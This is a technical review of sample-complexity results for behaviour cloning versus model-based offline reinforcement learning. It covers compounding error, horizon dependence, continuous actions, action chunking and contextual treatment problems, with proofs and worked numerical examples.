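# Imitating Experts or Learning a Transition Model: Sample Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning

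## The two approaches and how they are compared

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new situation, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible over many such steps. Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but in batch reinforcement learning the program must learn how to act solely from a fixed record of what somebody else did. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the word "offline" because "batch" can also mean the small set of examples that a training algorithm processes at one time. In one of their medical examples, the actions are tests and treatments, and the program learns from real patients' treatment histories because letting it experiment on patients while only partly trained would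 be unacceptable.

A learner can use such a record to copy what the doctors did, or to estimate how patients respond to treatments and then calculate what to do. Nair and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *PAC Bounds for Imitation and Model-based Batch Learning*, compared how much data each approach needs and favored copying. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee explained below.) They were also motivated by medical treatment, and their batch contains one recorded course of treatment per patient.

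### The formal setting

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (for a patient, say, blood pressure and the drugs already given) and a set of actions. A transition model $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the reward at each step. An episode starts from a randomly drawn state and lasts for a horizon of $H$ steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

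A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward it collects per episode. Some papers have no fixed horizon and instead discount rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In those papers $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

A trajectory is the record of one episode, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_H, a_H$, and the batch consists of $N$ trajectories. The policy that produced them is called the expert, although Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that their expert is an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal. Theorists often replace trajectories with single transitions drawn independently, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call a standard simplification. This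 matters when comparing sample sizes, because $N$ trajectories contain $NH$ transitions, but the transitions within one trajectory depend on each other.

### Cloning

Behaviour cloning treats the batch as a pile of labelled examples. Each recorded state is an input and the expert's action in that state is the correct label, so $N$ trajectories give $NH$ examples. The learner fixes a policy class $\Pi$, the set of candidate policies that it will consider, and picks the candidate that disagrees with the expert least often:

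$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(s_h^i)\neq a_h^i\}.$$

If the expert sometimes randomises, the learner instead picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. When there are few states, it can find this policy by counting. If the expert gave a drug on 8 of 10 visits to a state, the learned policy gives it there with probability 0.8. The learner also needs a default for states that never occur in the batch. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that acts at random in those states.

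Cloning can ignore the transition model, as *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows in a short derivation. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms $\pi(a_h|s_h)$ and transition terms $P(s_{h+1}|s_h,a_h)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which the transition terms are the same for every candidate policy, so dropping them does not change which policy has the highest likelihood.

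*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018) lists the 1988 ALVINN project among the first successes of imitation learning. In that project, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. The survey also notes that imitation learning differs from ordinary supervised learning, such as labeling photographs, because a policy's actions determine which states it faces next. One mistake can therefore lead to states the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. This problem is called compounding error.

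### Learning a model and planning in it

Model-based learning splits the same batch into triples of state, action and next state. The learner fixes a set $M$ of candidate transition models, called the model class, and picks the one that makes the recorded next states most probable. In small problems this is again counting. If action $a$ in state $s$ led to recovery 7 times in 10, the estimate $\hat P$ gives recovery a probability of 0.7.

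Planning then turns the estimate into a policy. It starts at the last step, where the best action is simply the one with the highest immediate reward, and works backwards:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{H+1}=0.$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the reward still to come if the learner takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. At each step the policy takes the action with the largest $Q_h$. This calculation is hard in large problems, so Nair and Doshi-Velez assume an oracle, PLAN, that returns an optimal policy for any transition model and reward function. Any error in the resulting policy therefore comes from the learned model.

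Jiang and Xie give the usual guarantee for the learned model. Given $n$ independent transitions, and provided that the true model is in the class, the squared error of the fitted model shrinks in proportion to $\log(|M|/\delta)/n$, where $|M|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. But this error is an average over state-action pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data, so the fitted model can be very wrong about a pair that never occurs and still satisfy the guarantee. This matters for planning because the maximum in the planning formula runs over every action, including those nobody tried.

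The two procedures also start from different information. Cloning does not use rewards, but planning requires them, so Nair and Doshi-Velez give their learner the reward function. Jiang and Xie also assume a known reward and consider this harmless because estimating rewards from recorded ones is an ordinary regression problem. That argument applies only when the batch includes rewards. The expert trajectories that Foster and colleagues study have none, so someone would have to supply the reward before planning. Osa and colleagues observe that for some tasks, such as driving or tying knots, showing the behaviour is much easier than writing down a reward for it.

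### What counts as doing well

Suboptimality is the expected total reward that a learned policy loses against a stated comparator. Two comparators are in common use, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. Foster and colleagues measure the loss against the expert, $J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)$. Kumar and colleagues measure it against the best possible policy $\pi^*$, and so do Nair and Doshi-Velez. The two quantities differ by the expert's own shortfall:

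$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^E)\big] + \big[J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Suppose the best policy earns 100, the expert 80 and a cloned policy 78. The cloned policy falls short of the expert by 2 and of the best policy by 22. More demonstrations can remove the shortfall of 2, but not the other 20. Nair and Doshi-Velez write the expert's shortfall as $\alpha$ and guarantee that cloning has an error of at most $\epsilon+\alpha$, where more data reduces only $\epsilon$. A planner that earned 90 would have a suboptimality of 10 against the best policy and $-10$ against the expert.

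The scale of the rewards also affects the comparison. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total reward in an episode can be as high as $H$, while Kumar and colleagues cap that total at 1. Bounds from the two conventions are comparable only after rescaling, and part of the apparent dependence on the horizon may come from the choice of units.

Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to bring suboptimality below a target $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A policy that meets this standard is called probably approximately correct, where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\epsilon$. For example, $\log(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ independent examples are enough to estimate the error rate of one fixed classifier, or 738 examples for an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number. When learning to act over many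 steps, sample complexity also depends on other quantities, chiefly the horizon, the size of the class and the coverage of the data. Jiang and Xie warn against dismissing these as constants. One textbook method, which reweights whole recorded trajectories to estimate how a different policy would have performed, can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The bounds usually depend on the logarithm of the class size, so going from a thousand candidate policies to a million only doubles that factor. This makes a large class practical, and a larger class is more likely to satisfy realizability, the assumption behind most guarantees that the truth is among the candidates. Realizability means that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy in cloning, and that $M$ contains the true transition model in model-based learning. Either assumption can hold without the other.

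Coverage describes how well the batch represents the states and actions that matter for a given procedure. A planner that compares every possible policy needs data on everything any of them might do, which is measured by a coefficient $C$. Matching one particular policy requires data only on what that policy does, which is measured by $C^*$. Expert demonstrations cover the expert's behavior perfectly but may cover nothing else.

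### A fork in the road

For example, suppose a traveller reaches a fork and turns left or right, and the episode ends at the next place. The left road leads to a town, with reward 0.6. The right road leads either to a meadow, with reward 1, or to a swamp, with reward 0. The learner knows the reward at each place but not where the right road leads, so its model class has two members, "meadow" and "swamp". The expert always turns left.

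The cloner turns left because all $N$ recorded trajectories turn left, and one trajectory would have been enough. The planner's two candidate models both predict that the left road leads to the town, so they fit the data equally well no matter how many trajectories are recorded. The planner therefore has to pick a model arbitrarily. It turns right if it picks "meadow" and left if it picks "swamp".

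| Where the right road really goes | Learner | Loss against the expert | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | Cloner | 0 | 0.4 |
| Meadow | Planner that picked "meadow" | −0.4 | 0 |
| Meadow | Planner that picked "swamp" | 0 | 0.4 |
| Swamp | Cloner | 0 | 0 |
| Swamp | Planner that picked "meadow" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Swamp | Planner that picked "swamp" | 0 | 0 |

The cloner always does as well as the expert, but it falls 0.4 short of the optimum whenever the meadow is real, however many left turns the data contain. Only the planner can do better or worse than the expert. Both learners satisfy realizability, and the model class is almost as small as possible, but the planner lacks coverage. A single recorded right turn would have supplied it.

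The example is somewhat unfair to planning, since a planner with a rule against untried roads would turn left and match the cloner. Without such a rule, planners tend to favour the options with the least data. Jiang and Xie describe the case of a single repeated choice among several options, where the learner estimates each option's average reward and picks the highest. An option with only a few trials can have the highest estimate by luck, even when the data contain plenty of evidence for a better one.

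### The case for a model

Many people would expect the opposite result, because a transition model contains no goal and can be reused when the goal changes. If the town burns down and its pay-off drops to zero, the planner changes one number and plans again, while the cloner keeps turning left because the expert did. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that draws on everything it has recorded. If it had made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, it could plausibly make one with onions and carrots without new data.

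A learned model can also help a learner do better than a mediocre demonstrator. Suppose two recorded deliveries pass through the same junction. One driver arrived quickly and left by a slow road, and the other arrived slowly and left by a fast one. A planner can join the two fast halves into a trip that nobody made, but a cloner sees each exit taken once and cannot tell which is better. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses, again for a single repeated choice, the rule of taking whatever the demonstrator took most often. If the best option makes up more than half of the recorded choices, the expected loss falls exponentially as data accumulate. If it makes up less than half, the rule can fail completely with any amount of data, because a worse option may be the most common and more data then make the rule more likely to choose it.

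Nair and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that model-based learning is often the method of choice when data are scarce, and that a model lets the learner explore what would have happened under other actions. Osa and colleagues likewise list data efficiency among its advantages in imitation, but add that some systems, such as deformable objects in contact, are very hard to model. The underlying difficulty, according to Levine and colleagues, is that a policy must act differently from the behaviour in the batch to do better than it, so the learner must answer "what if" questions that the batch may not settle. Kumar and colleagues surveyed experiments comparing imitation with methods that learn from rewards and found mixed conclusions.

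How much batch data does each procedure need to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert or of the optimum, and which properties of the expert, the data and the environment determine which procedure needs less?

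## How many demonstrations cloning needs: the proofs

Cloning is supervised learning, so with more data the learned policy makes fewer mistakes in the kinds of states the expert visits. A guarantee about reward also has to account for how much reward each mistake loses, which can be a lot in a long episode.

### The cost of one mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that cloning's guaranteed loss grows with the square of the horizon. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain why with a short sum. Suppose that each step pays between 0 and 1, that the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same situation), and that the learned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate and not the target loss of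 the previous section. Suppose also the worst about mistakes, namely that after the first one the learner never gets back on track and earns nothing more. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;\epsilon H^2 .$$

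With an error rate of 1% and a horizon of 50, the sum is 10.9 out of a possible 50. With a horizon of 100 it is 37.2, so doubling the horizon more than triples the loss. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the losses would be 0.5 and 1.

This bound limits how much a policy with a given error rate can lose, but it doesn't give the number of demonstrations needed to reach that rate. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound is tight using a three-state problem in which a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ can lose about $\epsilon H^2$. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would never produce such a policy there, because it can copy the expert perfectly from a single demonstration.

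### States missing from the data

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how much any learner must lose after seeing $N$ trajectories. They studied problems with few enough states to list, where the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, so the learner has to keep a separate record for each state at each step.

If the expert is deterministic, cloning copies it perfectly wherever the data contain that state at that step, and can go wrong only elsewhere. Suppose the expert is in state $s$ at a given step with probability $p_s$. The chance that all $N$ recorded trajectories miss this state and the next episode then lands in it is $p_s(1-p_s)^N$. This is never more than $1/(eN)$, or about $0.37/N$, because the data almost certainly include a common state and a very rare state hardly ever comes up again. Adding up over all the states gives an error rate of at most about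 $|S|/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The $\epsilon H^2$ bound then gives a loss of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

The number of actions does not appear, since one visit to a state reveals what a deterministic expert does there.

They also proved that no learner can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors, even if it runs $N$ episodes itself and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches. The reason is that in a state missing from the data, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess.

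In an example that illustrates the argument, a learner on a cliff path lands at random on one of $|S|$ ledges at each step. One ledge is common, and each of the others comes up with probability $1/N$. Each ledge has a safe move and a move that goes over the edge and ends all reward, and which move is safe depends on both the ledge and the step. After $N$ demonstrations, any given rare ledge is still missing from the data for a given step with probability of about 37%. A learner that lands on a missing ledge guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the episode. The total loss is about $0.09\,|S|H^2/N$, which matches the upper bound except for the constant. Being able to query the expert during practice would not help much, because the learner cannot choose where to land, and $N$ practice episodes show at most $N$ ledges per step, just as $N$ demonstrations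 do. Knowing the transition model would help, because it shows which moves lead over the edge, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove a better rate for learners that know it.

### Counting whole trajectories

The quadratic rate depends on the expert being free to change its behavior at every step. In practice, most learners use one neural network for all steps, which theorists call parameter sharing. If the safe move on each ledge of the cliff path were the same at every step, one visit at any step would show the learner that move, and each trajectory would offer $H$ chances to see a ledge instead of one.

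Foster and colleagues proved that this advantage holds in general. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward in an episode. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step by about $\log|\Pi|/N$, then multiplies by $RH$ to account for compounding errors. Each step is tight on its own, but their worst cases cannot happen together. The error rate reaches $\log|\Pi|/N$ only if a policy that makes a mistake in an episode makes mistakes at nearly every step. But a given error rate loses the most reward when each bad episode contains a single mistake, because the mistakes then affect as many episodes as possible.

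Counting whole trajectories avoids the problem. Let $q$ be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at least once during an episode. If they never disagree, they collect the same reward, so the expected loss is at most $Rq$. The value of $q$ is the same on the expert's episodes as on the learner's, because the two policies visit the same states until they first disagree. Errors therefore cannot compound because of differences between the training data and the states the learner visits.

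Each trajectory now counts as one independent example. A candidate policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $q$ of episodes will match all $N$ recorded ones with probability $(1-q)^N\le e^{-qN}$. Adding up over all the candidates in $\Pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate that fits the data perfectly has $q\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, and so

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

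This short argument needs deterministic candidates and a perfect fit. The main theorem of Foster and colleagues covers cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up $\log(1/\pi(a|s))$ over all the recorded actions. Minimizing it gives the highest-likelihood policy of the previous section. The proof compares the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Cloning brings this distance below $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. For a deterministic expert, the loss in return is at most $4R$ times the distance, which gives a bound of the same form as the one above with a larger constant. Foster and colleagues consider the greatest advantage of the logarithmic loss to be that it works for policies that randomize and is much easier to use in practice.

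If the reward at each step is at most 1, then $R=H$ and the loss is of order $H\log|\Pi|/N$. With parameter sharing, $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with the horizon, so the loss can be linear in $H$. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$, and the loss is again quadratic in $H$.

For example, suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 50, and the target is a loss of 5, or a tenth of the maximum reward. There are $4^{100}$ policies that act the same way at every step, so $\log|\Pi|$ is $100\log 4$, or about 139. If the policy can change at every step, the logarithm is 50 times as large, about 6,930. Setting $H\log|\Pi|/N$ equal to the target and ignoring constants gives these numbers:

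| Horizon | Target loss | Trajectories, one policy for all steps | Trajectories, separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1,390 | 69,300 |
| 500 | 50 | 1,390 | 693,000 |

In the second row the target is still a tenth of the maximum reward. With sharing, the number of trajectories needed for a given fraction of the maximum does not depend on the horizon. The constants matter when planning a real study, since the theorem's factor of 8 and 95% confidence raise 1,390 to about 11,400. The rate from Rajaraman and colleagues, which does not depend on the number of actions, gives 50,000 for the top right entry instead of 69,300.

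The linear rate is also the best possible in general. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner loses at least a constant times $H/N$. This holds even if the learner can query the expert and knows the transition model, and no mistake reduces the total reward by more than one step's reward.

### Experiments on the horizon

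To test these predictions, Foster and colleagues recorded trained experts in episodes of different lengths and cloned each expert into a new network of the same design. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. With this scaling, the theory predicts that the horizon makes no difference if the policy is no harder to represent in long episodes than in short ones.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right. For a given number of trajectories, the clone's loss was about the same at horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, an Atari game with nine actions where the policy sees only the screen, the loss fell slightly as the horizon grew. The suggested explanation is that longer episodes contain more examples of the expert's choices. These results support the prediction about the horizon, but they do not show that the logarithmic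 loss was responsible, because cloning Walker2d with squared error worked about as well.

The language task gave a different result. A small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and the horizon was the number of symbols left to write. For a fixed number of trajectories, the loss grew with the horizon. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer strings need a more complex expert, so the policy class has to grow even though the network shares its parameters across steps. As evidence, they found that the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, also grew with the horizon. In a simple driving game, both this measure and the loss rose only a little. The measure is indirect, but the results of both tasks are consistent with the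 explanation. Sharing parameters evidently does not keep $\log|\Pi|$ constant when the task gets harder with length.

### Experts that randomize

All the fast rates so far assume a deterministic expert. Suppose instead that the expert chooses between actions A and B with equal probability at the first step, and that the rest of the episode gives reward 1 at every step after A and 0 after B. A cloner copies the frequency of A in a batch of $N$ trajectories, which typically differs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt N)$. With 100 trajectories and a horizon of 50, the clone's expected return is typically about 2.5 above or below the expert's.

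Over many possible batches, these gains and losses cancel out. This is how Rajaraman and colleagues can prove that the loss averaged over batches is still only of order $|S|H^2\log N/N$ for a stochastic expert in a small problem. Someone with a single batch cannot count on the average, however. Foster and colleagues proved that for any learner there are problems in which the loss exceeds a constant times $\sigma/\sqrt N$ with probability of at least one in eight. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its total reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds the variance of the expert's total reward. Their bound for cloning has a matching leading term,

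$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}},$$

plus a smaller term that resembles the deterministic rate.

In the worst case, $\sigma$ is as large as $H$. With a policy class of the same size as in the example above, a loss of 5 then requires about 13,900 trajectories, compared with 1,390 for a deterministic expert. The gap widens for stricter targets, and a loss of 1 requires about 347,000 trajectories instead of 6,930. If no single choice matters much, $\sigma^2$ grows only in proportion to $H$ and most of the gap disappears.

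### What asking the expert would buy

Researchers long treated compounding errors as a reason to abandon fixed batches. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that train over several episodes and gradually shift control from the expert to the learned policy, and tested them on a racing game and Mario Bros. DAgger, the best-known successor, runs the learned policy, collects the action the expert would have taken in each state the policy reached, adds these actions to the training data and retrains.

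DAgger's advantage depends on recoverability, written $\mu$, which is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is close to $H$ on the cliff path and small when a driver drifts slightly within a wide lane. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, DAgger's loss is of order $\mu\log|\Pi|/N$, compared with $H\log|\Pi|/N$ for cloning. In the example above, DAgger would need about 1,390 trajectories with $\mu=1$, compared with 69,300 for cloning. With $\mu=50$ it would have no advantage, which is consistent with the lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues. If the policy shares its parameters across steps, the known bound for DAgger is $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$, which for $\mu=1$ gives the same 1,390 trajectories as cloning.

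For the kind of policy that most people train, this theory predicts little advantage from being able to query the expert. In the published version, Foster and colleagues call the gap "smaller than previously thought" and expect that interaction does help in practice for reasons the theory misses. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule but its second action is simple. A batch learner has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn how the expert recovers from it. In another, visiting one state that the expert never visits is enough to identify the expert, so a learner that explores does so almost immediately, while a batch learner never sees that state. They describe both examples as somewhat contrived.

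### When the class does not contain the expert

The guarantees above also assume realizability. Suppose the best policy in the class still disagrees with the expert on 1% of steps. Foster and colleagues show that cloning by minimizing the number of mistakes can then lose about $RH$ times that rate, or 25 out of 50 in the running example, and that more data will not reduce this loss. The quadratic loss can therefore return when the imitating network is too small or lacks information the expert used.

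They also prove a bound that multiplies the misfit by $R$ alone, without the extra $H$. But it uses a stricter measure of misfit, the chi-squared divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, which can itself grow with the horizon. If the closest policy in the class gives the expert's action a probability of 99% at each of 50 steps, the divergence is $0.99^{-50}-1$, or about 0.65. The bound then allows a loss of about 33 out of 50 before counting constants, which is no better than the first bound. If the policy gives zero probability to something the expert does, the divergence is infinite.

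### Continuous actions

So far, a mistake has meant an action that differs from the expert's. This definition works for choosing one of four drugs, but not for choosing a dose or a steering angle, because a learned value will almost never match the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) illustrate this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with a smooth function on an interval. A learner can estimate the function with an error of about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The disagreement probability $q$ is then 1, so the trajectory argument gives no useful bound.

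What matters instead is whether small deviations grow or die out. A system is stable in the sense these authors use if the effect of any nudge shrinks exponentially over time. One might expect cloning to be safe when the system is stable by itself and also stable under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can still fail badly. For some such systems, if the learned policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds at most a fixed amount of random noise, its loss is at least proportional to

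$$1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n ,$$

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error that $n$ demonstrations leave on the expert's own states. The factor is 11 for a horizon of 50 and 131 for a horizon of 100.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In a simplified version, the state has two coordinates, and the expert keeps the first at zero. If that coordinate deviates by a small amount $d$, the learned policy responds with some multiple $ad$. With the paper's parameter set to one half, the deviation at the next step is $(1.5+a)d$ in one system and $(-0.875+a)d$ in the other. The first system's expert would use $a=-1.5$ and the second's would use $a=0.875$, each removing the deviation in one step. But the demonstrations contain no deviations, so the learner cannot tell which expert it is copying. Even the best compromise, $a\approx-0.31$,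 makes the deviation grow by 19% per step in both systems, or about 5,400-fold over 50 steps.

Both systems are stable if the learner does nothing, so doing nothing would have been safe. But the demonstrations show how the expert reacts to the second coordinate, and copying that reaction cancels an interaction between the coordinates that keeps the first system stable. In the full construction, the first small deviation comes from a separate part of the problem where the expert's action is hard to learn exactly.

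This lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a policy of this kind, whether or not it also knows the rewards. Fitting a transition model to the same batch would not help, because both systems fit the data equally well. A learner that already knew the transition model could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

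The result is worse if the system is unstable without control, because the loss can then grow as $2^H\epsilon_n$ until it reaches its maximum, whatever the policy or algorithm. This is a worst-case bound, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no growth up to 500 steps. One way to prevent the growth is for the expert's own states to be spread out enough to show how it reacts to deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss of plain cloning is then at most proportional to $H$ times the error on the expert's states, apart from factors for the dimension and stability of the system.

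In simulations of the difficult stable system, the clone's performance got worse during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations went down. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Policies that executed several actions in a row without observing the state did much better than ordinary cloning.

### Remedies: chunks, noise and bins

Robotics researchers call this last technique action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that it works when the system is stable by itself. If the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the episode, is at most the error on the expert's states times a constant that does not depend on the horizon. Errors grow when the policy reacts badly to deviations. During a chunk the policy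 does not react, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the deviation. Predicting several actions but executing only the first does not help, because the policy still reacts at every step. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate with 100 demonstrations. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a low-level controller keeps the arm close to whatever position the policy requests.

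When the system is unstable, the demonstrations have to be collected differently. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during execution, but record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course in the directions where errors would grow, and the recordings show how the expert corrects them. Some demonstrations have to stay free of noise, because noise shifts the whole trajectory away from the expert's normal path and training on noisy demonstrations alone leaves an error that more data cannot remove. In simulations of a running cheetah, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert, and on a humanoid figure those methods could do worse than adding noise. Noise only has to be added once, before training, but it cannot be added to a batch that has already been recorded, such as a hospital's past treatment records.

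Another common practice is to divide each continuous action into bins and clone the choice of bin, which makes the logarithmic loss usable again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that this keeps the best possible sample complexity. Rounding adds an error that more data cannot remove, but the error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, meaning that nearby states lead to nearly the same probabilities over bins. Evenly spaced bins tend to satisfy the smoothness condition. Bins learned from the data can have a smaller rounding error on the expert's actions and still violate the condition, which can lead to large losses. The paper also shows that adding a learned transition model removes the need for smoothness and reduces the effect of the horizon on the rounding error.

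### A different environment

Even the best of these guarantees assume that the learned policy will face the same transition model that produced the demonstrations. If a hospital uses a policy cloned from another hospital's records, its patients may end up in states that those records do not contain, and no amount of data from the other hospital will fix that. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that may hand over control when it is unsure. It has demonstrations of the expert's states and actions from the old environment, but only the states the expert visited in the new one. The learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, compares it at each step with a small set of others that fit equally well, and hands over control as soon as one of them would act differently.

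For deterministic policies and a total cost of at most 1, about $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ trajectories of each kind are enough to keep both the learner's loss in the new environment before it stops and its chance of stopping unnecessarily in the old one below $\epsilon$. This bound does not depend on the horizon, but it grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ rather than $1/\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many trajectories. The loss does not include what happens after the learner stops, so the guarantee is useful only where someone else can take over.

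## The proof that cloning can succeed where model learning fails

Patients respond differently to the same drug, so a policy learned from past patients has to work for new patients with different transition models. Nair and Doshi-Velez study this problem when the relevant differences are observed. Each patient has a context $\theta$, a list of numbers describing, for example, the patient's physiology, and the transition model becomes $P(s'|s,a,\theta)$. They also give the example of a drone whose response to the controls depends on its weight and wingspan. The reward function and the distribution of starting states are the same in every context.

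The batch contains one trajectory per patient, labelled with the patient's context. The expert is deterministic and may act differently at different steps. The learner knows the reward function and must return a policy that maps a state, a context and a step to an action. The policy's value is an average over new contexts from the same distribution.

This is still an ordinary Markov decision process, with state $(s,\theta)$ and $\theta$ fixed during each episode, so the cloning guarantees of the previous section apply.

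### What cloning needs

Nair and Doshi-Velez measure the size of the policy class by its Natarajan dimension $d$, which can be finite even when the class contains infinitely many policies. An input is a combination of state, context and step. The class $\Pi$ shatters a set of inputs if there are two labelings, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that choose different actions on every input in the set, and if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some policy in $\Pi$ follows $f_0$ on one part and $f_1$ on the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that $\Pi$ shatters. The paper's appendix omits the condition that the two labelings differ, but without it every class would shatter every set. For example, the class of all policies on 100 states whose action depends only on the state has $d=100$, because $f_0$ can choose action 1 everywhere and $f_1$ action 2.

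Their upper bound on the number of trajectories is

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{H^4 d}{\epsilon^2}\left[\log\frac{Hd}{\epsilon}+\frac{d}{H}\big(\log H+\log|A|\big)+H^2\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right]\right).$$

With this many trajectories, the cloned policy's value is within $\epsilon+\alpha$ of the best policy's with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the gap between the expert's value and the best policy's.

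The proof starts with the error rate, which is how often the learned policy and the expert disagree on states the expert visits. Because the steps of a trajectory depend on each other, Nair and Doshi-Velez use a concentration inequality for Markov chains, which gets weaker the longer this dependence lasts. Every trajectory starts with a new patient, so the dependence lasts at most $H$ steps, and this accounts for the $H^2$ in front of $\log(1/\delta)$. The terms with $d$ come from counting the different patterns of mistakes that policies in $\Pi$ can produce on $NH$ recorded steps, of which there are at most $(NH)^d|A|^{2d}$. An error rate of $\epsilon/H^2$ can reduce the reward by up to $\epsilon$, and the data requirement grows with the inverse square of the error rate, which gives $H^4/\epsilon^2$.

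At one point, the counting argument swaps individual recorded steps between two independent batches. This is valid only if the steps within a trajectory are independent, but swapping whole trajectories instead would repair the argument.

The lower bound comes from a problem with only one decision that matters. In each context, one first action leads to a state that pays 1 at every remaining step, whatever the learner does there, and every other first action leads to a state that pays nothing. A wrong first action costs almost the whole reward, so the learner must classify contexts with an error rate below about $\epsilon/H$. This takes at least a constant times

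$$\frac{H\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\epsilon}$$

trajectories. In the running example, with 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 50, a target loss of 5 and 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 190 billion trajectories before constants and the lower bound about 1,030. The trajectory-counting bound from Foster and colleagues gives about 1,400 for the same problem. Most of the cost in the upper bound is therefore due to the method of proof and not to cloning.

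### A tree that expert data cannot resolve

The model-based learner receives the same expert trajectories and a finite model class $M$ that contains the true transition model. It returns one transition model, and its policy is the one the oracle PLAN returns for that model. Nair and Doshi-Velez prove that in some such problems no amount of data is enough for this learner to succeed.

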